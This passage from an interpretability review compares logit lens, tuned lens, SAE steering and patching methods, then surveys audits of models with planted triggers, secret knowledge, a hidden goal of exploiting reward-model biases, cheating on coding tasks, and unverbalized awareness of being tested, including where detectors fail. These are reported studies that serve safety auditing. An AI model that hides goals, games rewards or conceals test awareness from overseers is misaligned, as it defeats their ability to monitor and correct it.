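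The Llama figure is hard to interpret because, at the last layer, the lens and the model always give the same prediction for the next token. If steering usually produces the capital, then either the capital usually comes after the first generated token, the lens measurement checked for the wrong token, or the two measurements used different settings, and none of these would be evidence of a hidden channel.

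Nadaf also tried stronger decoders, starting with a restricted tuned lens that could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them. It decoded the answer in only one of 14 steering-only cases. (This check counted 14 such cases, not ten.) He concludes that layers using different coordinates doesn't explain the mismatch, but the restricted lens can't correct a rotation. If a layer stores "Paris" in coordinate 1 and the output layer reads it from coordinate 2, rescaling coordinate 1 won't help. The full tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues could correct this.

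The second decoder was a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the activation, with a control network trained on shuffled answers. The decoder recovered the answer in five of the ten steering-only cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, the logit lens scored 8 percent, the second decoder 91 percent and the control 35 percent. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder he tried.

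That description makes the decoders sound stronger than they were. The trained network was tested on words it had not seen in training, so many tasks required answers it had never been trained to give. This probably explains why it scored zero on plurals in the base Gemma model, where the plain logit lens scored 80 percent. Three of the five remaining cases concern colours, of which there were only about eight. A list of ten guesses can cover nearly all of them without using the activation, and the control scored as high as the real network, so the test could not have detected colour information even if it was there.

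Nadaf decoded the function vectors themselves and got fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy. On average, at most 3.5 percent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input. A low share is expected, because the same vector has to work for every input and cannot contain all the answers. Since vectors with unreadable word lists can still steer accurately, an unreadable list is no reason to discard a vector.

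### Comparing decoders by what they can change

Researchers can also turn a readout into an edit, which lets them compare methods that produce different kinds of output. For the logit lens, the edit adds a token's unembedding row u_t to the activation. For a tuned lens with matrix A, it adds Aᵀu_t, the direction that raises the token's logit fastest. For a linear probe, it adds the probe's weight vector, and for a sparse autoencoder, a feature's decoder vector. The evaluation should score both whether the intended concept appears and whether the text remains coherent, because a strong enough push towards "hair" will make almost any model write "hair hair hair", which would pass if only the concept were scored.

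AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, scores how well the steered text expresses the intended concept, how fluent it is, and how well the model still follows its instructions. SAE features did poorly on it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that part of the problem was that researchers usually choose features by what activates them rather than by the outputs they promote.

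They measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for its decoder vector. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model now ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they computed

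P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 reduces P by less than half a percent. In practice, the score is close to the probability of a single listed word.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while both were low in between. Few features scored highly on both. One layer-8 feature had variants of "primary" at the top of its list and an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature with "hair" at the top of its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately led the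 model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The "primary" feature has a readable word list that correctly describes what activates it, but amplifying the feature does not make the model output those words. This outcome was common among early features in Arad and colleagues' study and rare in Nadaf's. The two studies' rates of agreement are not comparable, because Arad and colleagues decoded the same direction they steered with, while Nadaf looked for the answer in an unsteered hidden state.

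Discarding features with low output scores made steering more effective. Without a filter, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Among features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random had no significant effect. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same word list. AxBench is a better check, since its scores don't depend on that list. The results below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B.

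| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on examples of each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from AxBench's because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable AI grader. The filter also removes a concept from the average if its feature scores poorly, instead of finding a better feature for it. The filtered score therefore covers fewer and probably easier concepts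 than the score for ReFT-r1. The result supports testing a feature's effect before using it, but it doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any given concept as well as trained methods.

Later work suggests that scoring features one at a time can also miss the best set for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found this across several steering methods and tasks when it examined the common practice of choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour. An autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, and features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. A low score for one feature therefore doesn't mean the autoencoder failed to capture the concept.

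### An intervention that creates its own pathway

So far, interventions have been the standard for judging renderings. But an intervention can change the output in the predicted way even if the network does not normally use the component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation.

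To copy the part along a unit vector v from run A into run B, a researcher replaces B's activation with

h_B + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh_B) v.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs but doesn't affect any later layer, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Let the activations on two inputs be h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0). Patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, from one input to the other doesn't change the output.

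We now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, and the difference of 1.41 times v is (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value that no ordinary input produces, and the output changes. The inputs differ in the disconnected part, and patching along v turns that difference into a change in the dormant part, which affects the output.

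Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, the model predicts that the recipient is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the name that isn't repeated. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes the name order using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces a desired change. They then copied the activation's value along that direction between sentences that differed only in name order. If the patch works, the model should prefer the repeated name.

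They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the correct name and the repeated name, on sentences not used to find the directions. A reduction of 100 percent means the model favors neither name on average.

| What they copied at layer 8 | Reduction in the gap | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
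| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has a substantial effect, but copying the entire MLP activation has none. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so a patch can succeed when the MLP has learned nothing about names.

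They found a stronger version of the same pattern in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, they searched for an MLP direction that would make the model give one fact's answer for the other, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions often worked, but copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also proved that each such patch is equivalent to adding the product of one column and one row to the MLP's weights. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

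Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common wherever one component passes a signal to another through the residual stream and an unused MLP lies between them. The MLP receives the whole stream, so its activation varies with the signal. Its hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, so many directions in that layer have no effect on its output. Other directions would write the signal back into the stream if something activated them. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which all information has to pass through, and checking more than the final output.

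### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions are a real part of how a network represents information. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the disconnected part, would also reject directions that everyone considers legitimate. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

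Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the signal, so Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as a faithful direction. Copying it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of (0, 0, 1) is disconnected, because raising the third coordinate by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch with this vector raises the output only to 1.8. The faithful direction would count as an illusion because the removal reduces its effect by 80 percent.

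This number depends on leaving the shortened vector at its length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in their own example it removes the loss. However, the rescaled test also passes the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. This happens because the network's output is a single number, so what remains of any direction after removing the disconnected part always points the same way. The example is therefore too small to show that the test rejects good directions in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers, but it does show that the test cannot be a general definition of an illusion.

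Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 small had a considerable effect, although it reversed only 4.2 percent of predictions. The average logit gap in this task was about 3.3, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1, and reducing such a gap by 46.7 percent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues also considered this effect too weak to matter and interpreted the 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a patch can halve a logit gap without changing any behaviour, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible when the gap is close to zero, but the average gap here was much larger.

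Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces "Rome" would pass even if it had nothing to do with how the model stores locations. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. The experiment shows the risk of fitting a direction to one example, but not how often a search over many facts would go wrong.

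The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 small carries the name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual stream after layer 8 gave 70 percent accuracy and the MLP activation gave 4 percent. The groups disagree about how to describe the MLP direction. The result correctly describes what happens when someone edits the activation, and in that sense "illusion" is the wrong word. But researchers usually patch a direction to argue that the model uses it, and here that claim would be false. The best evidence against it is that patching the whole activation failed, because this result doesn't depend on how one divides a direction into parts. That check isn't conclusive on its own, since an activation could carry two signals that cancel, but the result with random weights makes this unlikely.

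### When two tests share one error

Agreement between a rendering and an intervention is most valuable when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose 20 percent of meaningless components give a convincing word list and 10 percent pass an intervention test. If these errors are independent, only 2 percent pass both tests. If every meaningless component that passes the intervention test also gives a convincing word list, 10 percent pass both, and checking the word list rules out no further components.

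A rendering and an intervention can agree because both use the same output layer. The logit lens ranks tokens for a direction d by u_t · d. If a researcher adds s times d just before the output layer, each logit changes by s(u_t · d), apart from the effect of normalization. The word list and the intervention's effect then come from the same calculation, so they agree whatever role the direction plays in the network. This may partly explain why Arad and colleagues found high output scores mainly in late layers. In earlier layers, the remaining computation can change or block the effect, so agreement is more informative. The Jacobian lens has a similar problem when a swap edits the word the model is about to say.

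The two tests can also share a misleading vector. Let W_out be the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream, and let v be the sum of a disconnected part and a dormant part. W_out maps the disconnected part to zero, so

W_out v = W_out v_dormant.

Decoding v through W_out and the unembedding therefore shows only the dormant part, the same part that produces the patch's effect. For a direction that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the word list might well include "Rome". The rendering would appear to confirm the intervention, even though the dormant part is hardly active in ordinary runs. Neither test measures how active it normally is. A researcher could find this out by recording the activation along that part on ordinary text, or by copying the whole component.

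The tests are more independent when researchers find the vector with one method, read it with another, and judge the result without using the word list. Predicting an effect that is not in the list also helps, such as a number of legs changing from 8 to 6 when "spider" is replaced with "ant". If the tests disagree, that alone does not show which one was wrong. A readable component may have no effect because later layers erased its output or compensated for its removal. When a component has an effect but cannot be read, a different decoder may still be able to read it.

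## Tests on models whose hidden content is known

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of comparing renderings with interventions by training a known fact, trigger or goal into a network. They then give the network to a tester who doesn't know what was added, and count how often a rendering leads the tester to it.

Researchers who plant known content in a network have a correct description to compare a rendering with, so they can count what the rendering misses. An intervention measures an effect but does not supply such a description. To count false alarms, researchers also need a network without the planted content. Comparing the results with those of a tester who sees only the network's ordinary output shows how much the rendering adds.

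Planted content may be easier to find than content that arises in ordinary training, because fine-tuning on a small, uniform dataset can leave an unusually strong trace. The known answer also describes the network as a whole, so a particular activation may not hold the content when someone decodes it.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier, each a trigger that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label a picture "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the look of jellybeans. Four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which triggers the label "cicada". On new images, the patches worked 92 to 98 percent of the time, the styles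 82 to 100 percent and the objects 31 to 43 percent.

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that generate or assemble images meant to make the network give the wrong answer. For each trigger, they made 100 images per method and kept the ten with the best optimization scores. A different group of 100 people looked at each method's images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. People found the trigger no more than half the time with any one method, and no method was generally successful for the style triggers. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods and did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

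The results for feature visualization depended heavily on how the optimizer represented the image. When it adjusted the image's frequencies, as in the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, the pictures gave no convincing evidence of success. When a small network generated the image, visualizing the output unit for the wrong class was among the four best methods. The classifier and the unit were the same in both cases, so a failed rendering did not show that the unit was unrelated to the trigger. Visualizing ten units in the layer before the output worked less well than visualizing the output unit, although the researchers had chosen the ten for their influence on the wrong class.

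The task was easier than a real search for faults because the methods started from the class that the trigger produces, and people chose from a list that contained the right answer. The survey included no images from a clean network, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which may make these triggers much easier to find than real faults.

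They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an existing picture that influenced the network's answer. Even when the pictures contained a planted patch, most of these tools struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

### Models that keep a secret

In language models, researchers can plant knowledge that a model uses but refuses to state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to do this:

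- One gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without saying it. The word appears nowhere in its training examples or prompts.
- Another follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, but will not reveal what the instruction says.
- The third answers as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

The same group's earlier *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) tested only the secret word and found that both prompting and interpretability tools could recover it. In the larger study, the auditor was a small language model that was given the type of secret to look for and one prompt and response, with or without a tool's output. The table gives its success in percent, first on ordinary prompts and then on prompts that demanded the secret. For the hidden instruction,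 the figure is a similarity score that GPT-4 gave to the best of five guesses.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
| Transcript and logit lens words | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
| Transcript and descriptions of active SAE features | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| Transcript and words closest to those features | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |

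The table shows exceptions to Cywiński and colleagues' conclusion that the internal tools help consistently. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the SAE descriptions both lowered the score for the hidden instruction. The best tool also depended on the type of secret. SAE descriptions were the weakest tool for the secret word and by far the strongest for gender, so an auditor who didn't know the type of secret would not know which result to trust.

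When a prompt demanded the secret word, no tool helped much. The researchers think the model can refuse such a request without using the word internally, which would leave little for a tool to decode. If so, the tools failed more because of the choice of prompt than because of flaws in the decoders.

Simple prompting tricks worked better than any internal tool on two of the three secrets. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This raised the score to 96 percent for the hidden instruction and 95 percent for gender, but only to 4 percent for the secret word. Scores depended on the exact wording, ranging from 45 to 88 percent across ten openings in a preliminary test on gender, and the researchers used the best opening. They chose the internal tools' settings with similar care. For example, they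 decoded the gender model at first-person pronouns, which makes sense only to someone who already suspects that the secret concerns the user.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor outputs from tools applied to the original model, which had no secret. For the secret word, logit lens words from that model cut the auditor's success on ordinary prompts from 42 to 19 percent, and words from SAE features cut it to 9 percent. This is good evidence that the gains in the table came from what fine-tuning added. It also shows that irrelevant words can lead an auditor away from an answer it would have found from the transcript alone. The study does not measure false alarms in the usual sense, because the auditor always knew there was a secret to find.

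The way a secret is planted in a model affects how well tools can recover it. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the internal tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final models, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

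### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. This version was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

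An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, with different tools in different runs. The agent won if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Agents without NLAs won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not why the model had them.

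At 13 percent per run, five independent runs would have about an even chance of producing at least one correct report. The auditor would still have to identify which reports were correct. The win rate also does not measure how often an agent argues convincingly for a wrong motive. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no benefit.

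The verbalizer's own memory may explain part of the NLAs' success. The NLA's training text excluded the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the Haiku variant, which had already learned from them. It might therefore name the Oxford study from only a vague hint in the activation, much as the verbalizers in the experiments of Li and colleagues supplied facts that only they had learned. This matters for the claim that the activation held this content, though it may not matter to an auditor, since the memory came from the model being audited. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions reward-model biases that the activations don't encode.

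Prior knowledge also helped, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which could favour reports based on NLAs. They finalised the rubric before grading all the runs.

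In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same planted goal with the Jacobian lens. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer. The words appeared consistently, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a model trained without the goal. The logit lens showed neither word, even in the model with the goal. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, while an auditor would have had to notice them among others such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

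Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" often ranked in the lens's top ten, but they almost never did in a clean version of the model. However, many of these words already appeared when the model had trained only on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore have detected the model's knowledge about cheating rather than an intention to cheat.

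A third experiment gave the lens to an auditing agent, but without planted content. The agent assessed 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had been computing in six conversations, and a judge scored its answers and evidence out of ten. The lens did about as well as NLAs on four of the conversations. On the other two it did worse:

| Conversation | Jacobian lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt rewards even numbers, and the model gives one when asked for an odd number | 4.5 | 10.0 |
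| The model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

In the first case, the lens showed "reward" and "rejection". The agent considered these words too weak to establish that the model suspected a test. In the second, the lens showed no words specific to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, so the agent rejected the claim that the model had already assumed the user spoke Russian.

These scores favour NLAs because Gurnee and colleagues took the correct answers from the NLA study. The claim about Russian has some independent support, since the model still answered in Russian after researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The experiment had no agent that read only the conversations, although some conversations reveal a good deal on their own. In one, a faulty calculator returns 492 and the model reports the correct answer, 491.

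### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

A secret word or planted goal stays the same across prompts, so a tool can find it by detecting a constant trace of fine-tuning. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change from one prompt to the next and may not appear in the transcript. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the transcripts could conclude that Opus 4.6 noticed tests less often.

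Anthropic reports that NLAs detected suspicion on 26 percent of problems from one coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The second figure suggests few false alarms, though nobody knows how many of those users were testing the model. In one scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA missed suspicions that the model had put in writing, and it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the text. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

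Gurnee and colleagues compared a score based on the Jacobian lens with the NLA's flags at about 94,000 points in test conversations, 198 of which the NLA had flagged. Using all the flagged points and a sample of the rest, they found that a flagged point had a higher lens score than an unflagged one 85 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement between two renderings, and it would not make the score a practical alarm. If a threshold caught 80 percent of the flagged points and 20 percent of the others, it would pick out 158 flagged points and almost 19,000 others, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be at a point the NLA had flagged.

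Donnelly and colleagues planted a visible signal in Qwen3.5-27B to obtain a label for each response. They trained the model on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the sign in its written reasoning, but kept the sign in its answers. A tool that detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested should then be able to predict the sign from earlier activations.

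The sign is an imperfect label for whether the model believes it is being tested. When the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the invented family, the sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5 percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94 percent, good evidence that the sign depends on the idea of a test. But on a benchmark in which the model acts as an agent and can misbehave, the sign appeared in only 0.4 percent of answers even with that statement. The model may not have believed the statement, or it may have believed it and left out the sign, in which case a tool that correctly detected the belief would be scored as wrong.

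Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles asked whether the model believed it was being evaluated. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. None predicted the sign reliably, and they did not consistently beat chance, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Anthropic's study used different models and different exact scores, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the Jacobian lens looked much better when judged against another rendering than when judged against the model's behavior.
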